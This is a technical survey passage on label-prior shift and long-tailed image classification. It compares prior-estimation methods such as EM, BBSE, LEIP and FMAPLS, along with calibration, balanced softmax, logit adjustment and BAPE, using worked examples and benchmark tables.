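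Šipka and colleagues cite a proof by du Plessis and Sugiyama that EM fits a mixture of the class distributions to the test inputs. It looks for the frequencies π(y) that bring Σ π(y) p(x|y) as close as possible to the test distribution p_test(x). This might seem to require a generative model, but by Bayes' rule

Σ π(y) p(x|y) = p_train(x) Σ π(y) p_train(y|x) / p_train(y),

and p_train(x) does not depend on π. A calibrated discriminative classifier therefore gives the same estimate as a correct generative one.

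When test inputs are scarce, a user can add a mild assumption about the class frequencies. Šulc and Matas used a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of class frequencies. When its parameter α is above one, it makes equal frequencies more probable. Setting α = 3 has the same effect as adding two imaginary examples of each class in step 3. With this setting, the estimate for the four outputs above settles at 0.61.

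### Estimating them from error rates

A second family of methods counts the classifier's decisions. If p(x|y) stays the same, so do the classifier's error rates within each class. The rates form a confusion matrix, whose entry for row i and column k is the probability of predicting class i when the true class is k. The share of test inputs that receive each label is then

p_test(prediction i) = Σ p(prediction i | class k) p_test(k), with the sum over all classes k.

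A developer measures the matrix on labelled validation data, counts the predictions on the test data and solves for p_test(k). In the Gaussian example, the classifier trained at nine to one predicts "right" for 46.1% of right inputs and 1.8% of left ones. It predicts "right" for 41.6% of the reversed data. The estimated share of right inputs is therefore (41.6 − 1.8)/(46.1 − 1.8), or about 90%, which is correct.

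The division also magnifies chance variation. With 100 test inputs, the share of "right" predictions has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. Dividing by 0.443, the difference between the two rates, raises this to 11 points, so estimates above 100% will be common. Šipka and colleagues describe a classifier that is correct 80% of the time on both classes and assigns every test input to the first. The equations then give class frequencies of 4/3 and −1/3.

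Lipton, Wang and Smola's black box shift estimation (BBSE) solves directly for the ratio p_test(y)/p_train(y). It works with any classifier, calibrated or not, as long as the confusion matrix is invertible. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli et al., 2019) adds a penalty that pulls the estimated ratios towards one, meaning no shift. This method, RLLS, accepts some bias to reduce the variance of the estimates. Both groups then retrain the classifier, weighting each example by its class's ratio.

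Šipka and colleagues estimate the class frequencies directly. They choose the non-negative frequencies, summing to one, that make the observed counts of predictions most probable. In their example, the estimates are 1 and 0. A soft version uses average predicted probabilities instead of counts, which keeps information that is lost when each output is reduced to a single label.

### Why calibration matters

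Prior correction treats the classifier's outputs as true probabilities under the training frequencies. Neural networks are often overconfident. This needn't affect their accuracy before correction, but it makes the correction too weak.

Suppose a network doubles the correct log-odds in the two-Gaussian example, giving 4x − 2 log 9 instead of 2x − log 9. Its threshold is still 1.099, so its decisions don't change. If the classes become equally common, prior correction adds log 9 to the log-odds. This should move the threshold to 0 but moves it only to 0.549, and accuracy is 80.7% instead of 84.1%. If the class frequencies are reversed, the correction adds 2 log 9 and moves the threshold to 0 instead of −1.099, and accuracy is 84.1% instead of 93.0%.

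Temperature scaling fixes this kind of error by dividing all the scores that go into the network's softmax by one number chosen on validation data (2 in the example). Temperature scaling can't fix a network that systematically favours one class. If the average output for a class is above its frequency even on data like the training data, EM will estimate that the class has become more common when it hasn't.

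Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar therefore added a separate offset for each class during calibration in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration Is Hard-to-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2020). In their experiments, EM on outputs calibrated this way did better than retraining with BBSE or RLLS weights. Garg and colleagues related the two families of estimators in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020). Zhang, Batista and Kanhere summarise the relationship in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), saying that both families match distributions of outputs. BBSE and RLLS use the confusion matrix as the calibration, while EM needs a separate step to calibrate the probabilities of all classes.

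### Photographs with altered frequencies

Šipka and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-100, Places365 (photographs of 365 kinds of scene) and ImageNet. Their paper refers to fine-grained image classification, where the classes are closely related, but only their later dataset of plant species clearly fits that description.

In one set of experiments, they trained networks on long-tailed data and tested them on equally common classes. Training images per class ranged from 4 to 450 for CIFAR-100, from 5 to 4,980 for Places365, and from 5 to 1,280 for ImageNet. In another set, they trained on the full CIFAR-100 and Places365 datasets and made the test data long-tailed. The table shows accuracy in per cent without extra calibration, averaged over ten runs for CIFAR-100 and five for the others.

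| Dataset and training data | Uncorrected | Prior from plain matrix inversion | Prior from EM | Prior from soft, constrained matrix | True prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | 31.7 | 21.4 | 32.8 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Places365, long-tailed | 25.1 | 17.5 | 28.0 | 28.5 | 33.0 |
| ImageNet, long-tailed | 34.3 | 19.0 | 34.6 | 35.9 | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-100, full | 63.8 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
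| Places365, full | 58.2 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 88.1 |

Using the true prior improved accuracy in all five cases, by 2.4 to 30 percentage points. Discriminative networks can therefore recover part of the accuracy they lose when label frequencies change. The soft, constrained estimates achieved 42% to 83% of that improvement. Plain inversion of the confusion matrix lowered accuracy whenever the training data were long-tailed, probably because small errors in a large matrix produced large errors in the estimated frequencies.

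The 30-point gain on Places365 is unusually large because the test frequencies were so informative. When a few scenes are hundreds of times as common as others, knowing the prior resolves many uncertain cases, which makes the test easier. Reversing the shift gives a much smaller gain, as the second row shows.

Correcting the prior recovered less than half of the accuracy lost by training on the long-tailed CIFAR-100 set. Even with the true prior, the network was 34.1% accurate, while the network trained on the full set reached 63.8% before correction. The two figures come from different test distributions, so the comparison is rough. The long-tailed set also had only about a fifth as many images, assuming the usual exponential decline in class sizes. Some classes had only four images, and changing the prior adds no information about what those classes look like.

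Šipka and colleagues also retrained networks, drawing training images so that the classes occurred as often as in the test data. The retrained networks did worse than the corrected originals in every comparison. On long-tailed CIFAR-100 the retrained network reached 22.4%, nine points below the uncorrected one, and on ImageNet it reached 30.0%. Equal sampling shows the network each image from a four-image class about a hundred times as often as an image from the largest class, so it may have memorised the rare images. Šipka and colleagues ran each retraining experiment only once, but the gaps are large. Zhang and colleagues cite related evidence that weighting examples affects a deep network less as training continues.

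The prior to divide by can be either the label frequencies of the training set or the network's average output on that set. The two agree for a calibrated network. On long-tailed Places365, with the true test prior, dividing by the label frequencies gave 28.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points between runs, while dividing by the average outputs gave 33.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The average outputs include any systematic bias the network has toward a class, so dividing by them removes some of that bias.

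When the training classes were equally common, bias-corrected calibration raised EM's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 67.2% to 69.2%. With long-tailed training data, it lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 29.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 34.6% to 27.3% on ImageNet. Šipka and colleagues suggest that the offsets for individual classes fit errors in the validation data. Alexandari and colleagues' recommendation therefore does not extend to networks trained on long-tailed data.

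They then applied the methods to two datasets that were already imbalanced. A network trained on ImageNet's classes using noisy web images improved from 57.1% to 58.2% after correction to equal class frequencies. A classifier of 10,000 plant species improved from 38.0% to 41.4% on 2,072 photographs, using a prior estimated by EM. Those photographs can show at most about a fifth of the species, so EM may have helped mainly by lowering the probabilities of absent species. Neither result isolates the effect of label-prior shift. Web images, for example, may also differ from ImageNet's in appearance.

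### Newer estimators

Zhang and colleagues propose an estimator called LEIP, which works through the test inputs in order of confidence. It first counts the labels of the inputs with the most confident predictions. Then it takes the remaining inputs one at a time, corrects each output with the current count, and adds the resulting label to the count. A second pass corrects all the outputs with the final count and counts the labels again.

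They tested it on CIFAR-10 and MNIST with randomly drawn class frequencies in the test set. In the most extreme setting, one or a few of the ten classes usually dominated and several barely occurred. The table gives 1,000 times the mean squared error of the estimated ratios p_test(y)/p_train(y) for CIFAR-10 in this setting, with 2,500 validation images. Vector scaling is a calibration method with a separate scale and offset for each class.

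| Calibration | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| Vector scaling | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Calibration mattered more than the choice between EM and LEIP. It reduced EM's error by a factor of almost 16, while RLLS's error changed little because RLLS relies on the confusion matrix. With temperature scaling on MNIST, EM had lower error than LEIP in every setting Zhang and colleagues list, although they write that LEIP consistently outperforms EM.

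LEIP may also do worse when classes overlap more than they do in these datasets, because it counts predicted labels instead of averaging probabilities. In the two-Gaussian example where 90% of inputs belong to the "right" class, even a classifier with the correct prior predicts "right" for 93.8% of inputs, so counting its predictions would overestimate the share of the more common class.

Zhang and colleagues found that better estimates improved accuracy only slightly under the most extreme shifts and not significantly under milder ones. Average recall, or balanced accuracy, dropped significantly under extreme shifts. They conclude that current correction methods are not consistently effective, but the theory predicts this drop in recall. Prior correction is designed to maximize overall accuracy at the test frequencies, so it misclassifies more examples from classes that have become rare.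 A user who cares equally about every class should correct to equal frequencies, whatever the test frequencies are.

Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, extend the approach of adding a Dirichlet distribution to EM. Their method, FMAPLS, gives each class its own Dirichlet parameter instead of using the same one for every class, as the earlier MAPLS did, and updates these parameters along with the estimated class frequencies. They trained a network on long-tailed ImageNet and assigned long-tailed frequencies to the test classes in random order, so a class common in training could be rare in testing. The table shows results when the largest test class is fifty times the size of the smallest, averaged over 100 draws. The first column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated frequencies.

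| Estimator | Divergence | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 1.584 | 46.0% |
| RLLS | 0.967 | 45.8% |
| BBSE | 0.351 | 50.9% |
| MAPLS | 0.229 | 51.2% |
| FMAPLS | 0.180 | 52.8% |
| FMAPLS, online | 0.224 | 52.2% |

Šipka and colleagues found a different ranking of the older methods, obtaining 34.6% with EM and only 30.8% with BBSE on long-tailed ImageNet. Their networks and test frequencies also differed, so no single estimator seems a safe choice everywhere. Better estimates of the prior don't always raise accuracy. On a mildly imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, FMAPLS had about half the divergence of EM (0.053 against 0.109) but slightly lower accuracy (68.3% against 68.5%). The tables don't include results for an uncorrected network or the true prior, so they don't show how much accuracy the correction gained.

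The online version updates its estimate after each input and does not store earlier ones, so it suits a device that receives a stream of images. The estimate settled after about 1,500 to 2,000 inputs on CIFAR-100 and 10,000 to 11,000 on ImageNet, or roughly 10 to 20 inputs per class. If the class frequencies changed faster than that, the estimate would lag. Hu and Barria show that a user can make it adapt faster, but that doing so increases the error.

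Alsulaimawi also estimates the prior online, from the labels of confidently classified inputs. If the class frequencies change smoothly and few inputs lie near the threshold, the total excess cost over a classifier that always knows the prior grows no faster than √(T log T) for T inputs, so the excess per input tends towards zero. This depends on the confident labels being representative, which they may not be if one class is easier to recognise than another.

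### Vision-language models

CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, can classify images without further training. It compares an image with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and turns the similarities into probabilities. Nobody has counted how often each class occurred in its training data, so there is no known training prior to divide by.

Han, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training*, assume that all classes were equally common in CLIP's training. They run EM on the outputs for the images received so far and mix the result with a preset prior, which counts for less as more images arrive. With the largest CLIP model they tested, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 79.1%. On 13 other datasets, average accuracy rose from 55.6% to 58.2% with one version of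 CLIP and from 66.0% to 67.3% with another. The largest single gain was on satellite images, from 31.6% to 40.3%.

However, Han and colleagues' last step is the opposite of prior correction. With equal training frequencies, prior correction would multiply each output by the estimated test frequency, but they divide by it. If CLIP gives two classes 50% each and the estimated frequencies are 60% and 40%, prior correction gives 60% and 40%, while their formula gives 40% and 60%.

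Dividing by the estimate can still help when the test classes are equally common, as they are in ImageNet. An uneven estimate then reflects CLIP's bias toward certain labels, and dividing by it reduces that bias. Han and colleagues do not describe a test in which they changed the label frequencies. Their results are evidence of the bias, but the same formula could make predictions worse in a stream where one class really is common.

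A more frequent problem for these models may be that most classes never occur. A photo album, for example, contains only a few of the thousand classes in the label list. Rahman and Maass (2026) note in *GRAFT* that methods that adapt to unlabelled images can then be tens of percentage points less accurate than the unadapted model. One reason is that many of these methods implicitly treat all classes as equally common, so they can still assign images to absent classes.

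GRAFT is a generative model of CLIP's image features, with a Gaussian for each class, and it estimates the class frequencies as

π(k) = (n(k) + c) / (N + Kc),

where n(k) is the number of images currently assigned to class k, N is the number of images, K is the number of classes and c is a small constant. In a batch of 64 images with 1,000 possible classes and c = 0.5, a class with sixteen images gets a prior 33 times that of an absent class. The constant keeps absent classes above zero, so that they can reappear in a later batch.

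### When nobody can estimate the prior

A developer who has to choose a threshold before any test inputs exist can use the minimax approach, which minimises the highest error rate that any test prior could produce. That rate occurs when the test set consists entirely of the class with the highest error rate. With two classes and one adjustable threshold, the minimax choice is therefore the threshold at which both classes have the same error rate.

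For the symmetric Gaussian classes with means −1 and +1, correcting to equal frequencies already gives this threshold. In the earlier example with a narrow class (mean 0, variance 1) and a wide one (mean 2, variance 9), a logistic regression trained on equal classes correctly classifies about 81% of the narrow class and 64% of the wide one. Moving its threshold on the input to 0.5 gives 69.1% for both. This raises the lower of the two rates by about five points but lowers accuracy on equally common classes from 72.8% to 69.1%.

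Guarding against every possible prior is often unnecessary. A screening programme, for example, does not need to prepare for half its patients having cancer. If the right-hand class in the symmetric example makes up between 5% and 20% of the inputs, correcting for 20%, the hardest case in that range, gives the lowest worst-case error rate. That rate is 11.2%, compared with 15.9% for the unrestricted minimax rule.

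Minimax classifiers need no test inputs, but they need a reliable estimate of each class's error rate. With only four validation images of a class, the measured error rate could easily be 0% or 50% by chance, which would shift the threshold.

### Failures that generative classifiers share

A generative classifier also needs the test prior. If the prior is unknown, the user has to estimate it, and EM fits the same mixture for generative and discriminative classifiers. Having too few test inputs therefore affects both in the same way. If the four outputs in the EM example had come from a generative model with equal priors, the estimate would still rise towards 1. Šipka and colleagues advise against changing the prior when there are extremely few test inputs.

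Generative models have a problem similar to poor calibration, because they produce wrong likelihood ratios when their densities are wrong. If naive Bayes is given the same measurement twice, it treats the copies as independent evidence and doubles the log-likelihood ratio, from 2x to 4x. The threshold is still right with equal priors, but with any other prior it moves only half as far as it should, as it does for the overconfident network.

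If a class was absent from training, a discriminative classifier has no output for it and a generative classifier has no density for it, so both assign its inputs to known classes. This inflates the estimated frequencies of those classes. A generative classifier can at least compute how probable an input is under each known class and flag one that is improbable under all of them, although this does not identify the new class.

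Correcting the prior can add errors when p(x|y) has changed. Suppose a new instrument adds 0.5 to every measurement in the two-Gaussian example, while the classes stay at nine to one. The classifier now predicts "right" more often. The confusion-matrix method treats this as a change in class frequencies and estimates the share of "right" inputs as 22%, although it is still 10%. The threshold should rise from 1.099 to 1.599, but the correction lowers it to 0.635. Accuracy is 91.6% without the correction and 86.5% with it. A generative classifier with the old densities and the same estimated prior would make the same errors.

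A generative classifier does not need the training prior, whereas prior correction of a discriminative classifier has to divide by it, which is difficult with models like CLIP. A generative model can also refit its densities to unlabelled test inputs, as GRAFT does when it moves the centre of each class. Refitting could correct for a change such as the new instrument's, but a class with few test images may move towards the images of another class. GRAFT limits this risk by tying each class to its text description and to classes with similar descriptions.

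## Long-tailed image benchmarks

In a long-tailed dataset, a few head classes have most of the examples and many tail classes have only a handful each. Researchers often make one by removing images from a balanced dataset, then test on equal numbers of images from every class. This combines the two kinds of imbalance, because the classifier's implicit prior is wrong for the test data and the tail classes have few training examples.

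CIFAR-100-LT, the usual long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, keeps 500 images of the first class and reduces the number by a constant factor from each class to the next, down to 5 for the hundredth. About 10,800 of the original 50,000 images remain, and a class in the middle has about 50. ImageNet-LT has 115,800 training images in 1,000 classes, with 5 to 1,280 images per class. Places-LT is a similar version of Places365. iNaturalist 2018 is naturally imbalanced. It has 437,500 photographs of 8,142 species, with 500 times as many of the most common species as of the rarest.

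The largest class of ImageNet-LT makes up 1.1% of the training images and the smallest makes up 0.004%, whereas every class makes up 0.1% of the test images. Removing images at random within a class does not change p(x|y), so this is a label-prior shift with a known test prior. But the smallest class has only five training images, which can't represent its variety and so limit what a network can learn about p(x|y). *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the test images of tail classes remain widely scattered in a network's feature space.

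Most papers report accuracy separately for many-shot classes (more than 100 training images), medium-shot classes (20 to 100) and few-shot classes (fewer than 20).

### Class frequencies in the output weights

The last layer of a softmax network gives each class the score

w_yᵀz + b_y,

where z is the vector of features that the rest of the network extracts from the image, w_y is the class's weight vector and b_y is a constant. For Gaussian classes that share a covariance, the class frequencies affect only the constant. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, found a different pattern in networks trained on ImageNet-LT. The constants had a negligible effect on the predictions, but the length, or norm, of w_y was greater for classes with more training images.

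A longer weight vector gives its class a larger share of the feature space. Apart from the constant, the score is the length of w_y times the length of z times the cosine of the angle between them. If the weight vectors of a common and a rare class are 60° apart and equally long, the boundary is 30° from each. If the common class's vector is 1.5 times as long, the boundary is 49° from that vector and 11° from the rare class's.

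The lengths of the weight vectors can act like per-class constants because the features are usually nonnegative, so their average over all images is far from zero. The part of w_y that points along this average adds a similar amount to the class's score for every image. But a longer vector also magnifies every other difference between images, so subtracting one number per class does not exactly undo its effect. The implicit prior in a deep network may therefore be harder to isolate than the intercept of a logistic regression.

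Kang and colleagues kept the features fixed and changed only the last layer, in four ways:

- They retrained it on batches that contained all classes equally often.
- They divided each weight vector by its length raised to a power τ, which was 0.7 for ImageNet-LT. A vector that was 1.5 times as long as another is then only 1.13 times as long.
- They learned one scale factor per class from class-balanced batches and left the directions of the vectors alone.
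- They discarded the layer, averaged the features of each class's training images and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average.

The table gives the accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-LT with ResNeXt-50, a 50-layer convolutional network.

| Last layer | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Nearest class mean | 56.6 | 45.3 | 28.1 | 47.3 |
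| Retrained on balanced batches | 61.8 | 46.2 | 27.4 | 49.6 |
| Weights divided by length^0.7 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 49.4 |
| Learned scale factors | 60.2 | 47.2 | 30.3 | 49.9 |

### Nearest class mean as a generative classifier

The nearest-class-mean rule is the Bayes classifier for Gaussian classes with equal frequencies and the same spherical covariance. The log-density of class y at a feature vector z is then a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance to the class mean, so the nearest mean belongs to the most probable class. The rule is therefore a simple generative classifier with a uniform prior, applied to features that a discriminative network has learned.

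Replacing the last layer with this rule raised few-shot accuracy from 7.7% to 28.1%. The features already contained most of the information needed to recognise these images, but the old output weights made little use of it. Overall accuracy rose by only 2.9 points, because only about 14% of classes are few-shot and many-shot accuracy fell by 9.3 points.

The generative form does not seem to have caused the improvement. The three discriminative layers started from the same features, removed much of the same prior, and scored 2.1 to 2.6 points higher than the class means. The pattern is similar on Places-LT, with 30.2% for ordinary training, 36.4% for class means and 37.9% for shortened weights. On iNaturalist, using the 50-layer network after 90 passes through the data, the class means scored 58.2%, below the uncorrected network's 61.7%. Apparently, a spherical Gaussian described the species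 so poorly that it lowered accuracy more than the wrong prior did.

Even with a balanced last layer, the network recognised only about 30% of few-shot images on ImageNet-LT, half the rate for many-shot images. Scarce data is the obvious explanation, though the few-shot classes could also be harder to recognise. On iNaturalist, dividing each class's last-layer weights by a power of their length gave accuracies of 65.6%, 65.3% and 65.9% for many-, medium- and few-shot classes. Few-shot classes therefore do not always have lower accuracy once the prior is corrected. Many iNaturalist species have close relatives in the dataset, so the network may learn useful features for one species from photographs of others.

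Kang and colleagues conclude from comparisons of sampling methods that imbalance might not be an issue for learning good features. Features from ordinary sampling worked better than features from class-balanced sampling, and retraining the whole network on balanced batches gave 46.3%, against 49.5% for retraining the last layer alone. However, all these runs used the same long-tailed images. These comparisons show that repeating the rare images does not improve the features, but not how good the features would be with the same number of images spread evenly over the classes.

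### Removing the prior during training

A developer can also keep the prior out of the scores from the start. Let s_y(x) be the network's score for class y, and suppose that the softmax of the scores should give the right label probabilities for balanced data. With equal class frequencies, Bayes' rule makes these probabilities proportional to p(x|y), so exp(s_y(x)) must be proportional to p(x|y) too. On the training data, the right probabilities are proportional to n_y p(x|y), where n_y is the number of training images of class y. The training loss should therefore use

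q_train(y|x) = n_y exp(s_y(x)) / Σ n_y′ exp(s_y′(x)), with the sum over all classes y′.

Minimising cross-entropy makes q_train(y|x) match the training distribution. The class frequency n_y is a factor in both, so it cancels and the learned scores don't contain it. At test time, the developer drops n_y and uses the ordinary softmax. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020) call this method balanced softmax in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*.

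Menon and colleagues proposed the same loss in 2021 as one form of logit adjustment (a logit is a score before the softmax). *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives the other form, which is prior correction with a uniform test prior. The network trains in the ordinary way, and the developer then subtracts log p_train(y) from the logit for each class y.

In an example with 1,280 training images in one class and 5 in another, an image is twenty times as probable under the rare class as under the common one. A network that has learned the training distribution gives the rare class odds of 20 × 5/1,280, or a probability of 7.2%. With balanced softmax, the scores give odds of 20 to 1, or a probability of 95.2%. The difference in log-odds is log 256, or 5.55.

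Balanced softmax also shifts the training loss toward rare images. When the two classes have equal scores, the ordinary loss is log 2, or 0.69, on an image of either class. The balanced loss is 5.55 on a rare image and 0.004 on a common one. To reduce the loss on a rare image to 0.69, the network must score the rare class 5.55 higher than the common one.

With unlimited data, both forms lead to the classifier with the lowest average per-class error. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses that logit adjustment requires the unadjusted network to at least be calibrated on the training distribution. Other prior corrections have the same requirement.

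Ren and colleagues also derive a correction from a bound on the test error. The bound is looser for classes with few examples, so the correction gives those classes a larger margin, but it uses n_y raised to the power 1/4 in place of n_y. For the classes with 1,280 and 5 images, the correction would then be a factor of 4 instead of 256. The full factor, which follows from the label-shift argument, worked best in their experiments, and they suggest that the bound may not be tight.

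Combining balanced softmax with class-balanced batches corrects for the prior twice. The batches already contain all classes equally often, but the loss still includes the class counts n_y, so the best scores become proportional to p(x|y)/n_y and favour the rarest classes. Ren and colleagues found that this combination can reduce accuracy. They still needed some resampling for LVIS, a dataset of labelled objects whose largest class has 26,148 times as many examples as its smallest, because the rarest objects hardly ever appeared in a batch. They therefore let the sampling rates adapt during training. With this addition, they report better results than earlier methods on all five datasets they tested.

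### How much of the prior remains

The gain from logit adjustment is difficult to read off published tables, because networks also improved in other ways. *BAPE* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 55.1% for logit adjustment on ImageNet-LT with ResNet-50, whereas Kang and colleagues had reported 41.6% for ordinary training of the same network. But the newer run was also more accurate on many-shot classes (65.5% against 64.0%). Removing a prior that favours these classes should have lowered that accuracy, as shortening the weights did, by 7.4 points. Some of the 13.5-point difference must therefore come from better training, such as stronger random alterations of the images.

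*Prior2Posterior* (2024) provides a cleaner measurement of how much prior is left after such methods. Like Šipka and colleagues, it divides by the network's average predictions instead of the label frequencies. Applied to six published results on each dataset, the extra correction raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 points on ImageNet-LT and by 0.4 to 1.7 points on iNaturalist. The original methods already used rebalancing or other remedies for long tails. The small gains suggest that these methods had removed most of the prior that a single factor per class can remove, and that most of their remaining errors have another cause.

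### Why loss weights fade

A more common remedy is to weight the loss on each example, as King and Zeng do for logistic regression, with larger weights for rare classes. This works when the classes overlap and data are plentiful, but deep networks can usually fit every training example, whatever its weight.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 17 weightings that ranged from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, its answers were no longer clearly related to the weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting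 point. Averaging raises the first figure, since each weighting's answer was a majority vote over nine runs, but the models should have disagreed far more if such extreme weights had a lasting effect. The effect of weighting also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases.

A one-dimensional example explains the result. Suppose the common class's training points all lie at or below −0.5 and the rare class's at or above 1.5. The classifier's log-odds for the rare class are a(x − t), where t is the threshold and a is the steepness. The classes do not overlap, so training can reduce the loss indefinitely by increasing a. When a is large, nearly all the loss comes from the two points closest to the threshold:

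W exp(−a(1.5 − t)) + exp(−a(t + 0.5)),

where W is the weight on the rare class. For a given steepness, this is lowest at t = 0.5 − log W/(2a). The weight moves the threshold away from the midpoint, but by less and less as a grows. Balanced softmax has a similar problem, because its offset is a fixed number added to scores that keep growing. In the same example, it gives t = 0.5 − log(n_common/n_rare)/a. The table shows the thresholds for W = 256 and for class sizes in the ratio 256 to 1.

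| Steepness a | No correction | Loss weight of 256 | Balanced softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.497 | 0.494 |

For linear classifiers, theory predicts that the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes during training. That boundary depends on where the training points lie, not on how heavily each one is weighted. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extended this theory to deep models.

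In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect of the weights. In the example, the penalty stops a from growing, so the threshold stays away from the midpoint. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, does not penalise large parameters and had no such effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, also restored some of the effect, though Byrd and Lipton could not establish why. The strength of the correction for class frequencies therefore depends on a regularisation setting that normally serves another purpose.

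Even if the number of copies of an example eventually stops mattering, class frequencies can still affect a network that fits its training data perfectly. A larger class also has more distinct examples, which extend further from its centre, as in King and Zeng's account of rare events. The highest of 1,280 draws from a standard Gaussian is on average 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.2 for the highest of five draws. If two well-separated Gaussian classes have 1,280 and five training points, the midpoint between their nearest points is on average about one standard deviation too close to the rare class. Loss weights can't remove this error once training has gone far enough. Real training usually stops earlier and includes some regularisation, so this error and the implicit prior probably both contribute to the results on long-tailed benchmarks.

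### An explicit Bayes classifier on learned features

BAPE, the method of Du and colleagues, develops the idea behind nearest class means. It scales every feature vector to length one and describes each class by a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a Gaussian on the surface of a sphere. Its density at z is proportional to exp(κ_y μ_yᵀz), where μ_y is the mean direction of class y and κ_y is its concentration, a measure of how tightly the class clusters. Bayes' rule gives

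p(y|z) ∝ π_y exp(κ_y μ_yᵀz) / C(κ_y),

where π_y is the explicit prior and C(κ_y) makes each density integrate to one.

This is again a linear layer, with weight vector κ_y μ_y for class y. The vector's length measures how compact the class is, and a separate term, π_y, accounts for class frequency. In an ordinary softmax layer, the length reflects both compactness and frequency. Du and colleagues found that the lengths of the weight vectors in a logit-adjusted classifier were strongly correlated with class frequency, while the values of κ_y were not. With equal concentrations and a uniform prior, BAPE reduces to choosing the class whose mean direction is most similar to the feature vector.

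A few images give an unstable estimate of μ_y and κ_y, so BAPE adds imaginary observations to each class, forty for every real image on CIFAR-100-LT. Gradient descent adjusts the direction of these observations, and their influence fades during training. At test time, BAPE also changes the concentrations to allow for differences between the features of training and test images. This step changes p(z|y) rather than p(y), so it can address one consequence of scarce data that prior correction cannot.

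The table compares BAPE with logit adjustment, using results from Du and colleagues' own runs. They used ResNet-32 for CIFAR-100-LT and the larger ResNet-50 for ImageNet-LT. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Dataset and training | Method | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT, 200 epochs | Logit adjustment | 67.2 | 51.9 | 29.5 | 50.5 |
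| CIFAR-100-LT, 200 epochs | BAPE | 68.7 | 53.2 | 32.9 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, 400 epochs | Logit adjustment | 68.1 | 53.0 | 32.4 | 52.1 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, 400 epochs | BAPE | 70.2 | 55.0 | 34.1 | 54.1 |
| ImageNet-LT, 90 epochs | Logit adjustment | 65.5 | 53.2 | 32.3 | 55.1 |
| ImageNet-LT, 90 epochs | BAPE | 66.3 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 56.7 |
| ImageNet-LT, 180 epochs | Logit adjustment | 68.0 | 52.5 | 34.2 | 56.0 |
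| ImageNet-LT, 180 epochs | BAPE | 67.5 | 55.3 | 37.9 | 57.6 |

BAPE was 1.6 to 2.0 points more accurate overall. The gain was largest on few-shot classes in three of the four comparisons, but in the longer CIFAR-100-LT run it was smallest on those classes. On iNaturalist, BAPE reached 72.3% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for logit adjustment.

These gains are weak evidence for generative classification. BAPE trains its features to maximise p(y|z), so only its last layer is generative. Its predictions also combine this layer with a second, logit-adjusted layer on the same network, and combining two classifiers often helps whatever their type. BAPE also processes three altered versions of each image, one for the logit-adjusted layer and two for the generative layer. Logit adjustment closed most of the gap on CIFAR-100-LT when trained for twice as long, reaching 52.1% against 52.5% for BAPE's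 shorter run.

In an ablation on CIFAR-100-LT, BAPE with neither imaginary observations nor adjusted concentrations reached 47.3% accuracy, 3.2 points below logit adjustment. Adding the imaginary observations raised accuracy to 50.9%, and adjusting the concentrations as well raised it to 52.5%. BAPE's advantage therefore depended on better handling of p(z|y), since an explicit prior alone was not enough to beat a discriminative classifier whose prior had been removed. Adjusting the concentrations raised few-shot accuracy from 28.0% to 32.9% but lowered many-shot accuracy by 0.8 points.

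BAPE has the highest overall accuracy in Du and colleagues' comparisons with about twenty other methods. With ResNeXt-50 on ImageNet-LT, it reached 57.6%, ahead of logit adjustment at 56.5% and ResLT at 56.1%. But *Prior2Posterior* reports 57.8% for BCL, a 2022 method missing from the BAPE tables, and 58.1% for BCL with its extra correction. The training settings may differ, so gaps this small do not establish a ranking.

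### Image generators trained on long-tailed data

A full generative classifier for images would model p(x|y) over the images themselves rather than over features from a discriminative network. Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, can do this when given a class label, but they also learn rare classes badly. *CORAL* (Rodriguez, Stromberg et al., 2025) reported that such models, when trained on long-tailed data, produced tail-class images of lower quality and less variety, often with features of the head classes.

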